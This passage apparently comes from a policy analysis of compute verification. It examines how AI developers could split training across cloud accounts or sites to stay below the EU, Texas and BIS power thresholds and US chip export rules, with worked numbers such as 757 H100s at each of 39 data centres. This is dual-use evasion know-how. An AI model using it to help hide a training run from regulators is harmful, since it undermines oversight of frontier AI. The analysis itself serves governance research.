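Splitting work can help a developer even if all its training stays in its own building. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring cloud use below the reporting threshold, partly because a rival could free its own chips for training by renting processors for many small tasks, none of them suspicious in itself.

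Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their proposed procedure fails if the parallel parts of a training run exchange almost no data. A developer might achieve this by training specialised parts of a model separately and joining them at the end, but researchers have shown this only at small scales.

### Thresholds in kilowatts and megawatts

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes data centres report their energy use if their installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025 sets standards for connecting new loads of 75 megawatts or more to the grid. Both laws produce records that a verifier might use, though neither is meant to detect AI training.

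Both laws apply their thresholds by location. The EU defines a data centre as a structure or group of structures and measures the equipment inside, so adding a second meter doesn't split one data centre into two smaller ones. The Texas act refers to the total load at a single site, even if that site has several connections. Neither law adds together the loads of separate sites with the same owner. Texas does require disclosure of similar requests for power elsewhere in the state, but only from customers already above the threshold, and the purpose is to expose speculative applications.

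The 40-megawatt cluster in the earlier example could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days without reaching the Texas threshold, so its owner wouldn't need to split it up. Staying below the EU's threshold would require spreading the same chips over roughly 80 sites. One of Rahman's 16-chip nodes would draw only about 22 kilowatts.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used a power threshold. Its May 2025 guidance advised chip exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the cluster were split across five sites, each would draw about 8 megawatts and escape that scrutiny.

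Electricity accounts are easier to link than cloud accounts when the sites are close together, because a meter at the local substation records the combined load of every customer the substation supplies, whatever names are on the bills. If the sites are in different regions, the verifier again needs ownership records from several companies.

### Customer checks in American law

Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the United States proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). Providers could have obtained an exemption by adopting other measures against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS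 Products* reports that joining a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing would have counted in their favour.

The rule appears to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as proposed but not enacted, and Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders it was based on, is no longer in force. Even the full rule would not have covered American customers, including the developer in the five-account example if it were an American company.

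A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips if the supplier knows that the receiving data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating based on a chip's peak speed. The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed this limit.

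The rule has several defences against splitting. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule depends on a customer's ultimate parent, so it still covers a subsidiary elsewhere, and that it also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre refuses to provide them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

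A restricted company could still rent 757 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres, though it would need 39 data centres to match the 29,000-chip cluster. If it connected them by low-communication training, a regulator might argue that they had become linked. But the licence requirement depends on what each operator knows, and each would know only about its own share.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the authority to regulate this. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such rentals.

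The limit applies to the capacity a data centre makes available, so the rule doesn't require anyone to count operations or distinguish training from inference. The rule also excludes data centres in the United States, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company could therefore rent any number of chips in Texas without triggering the limit.
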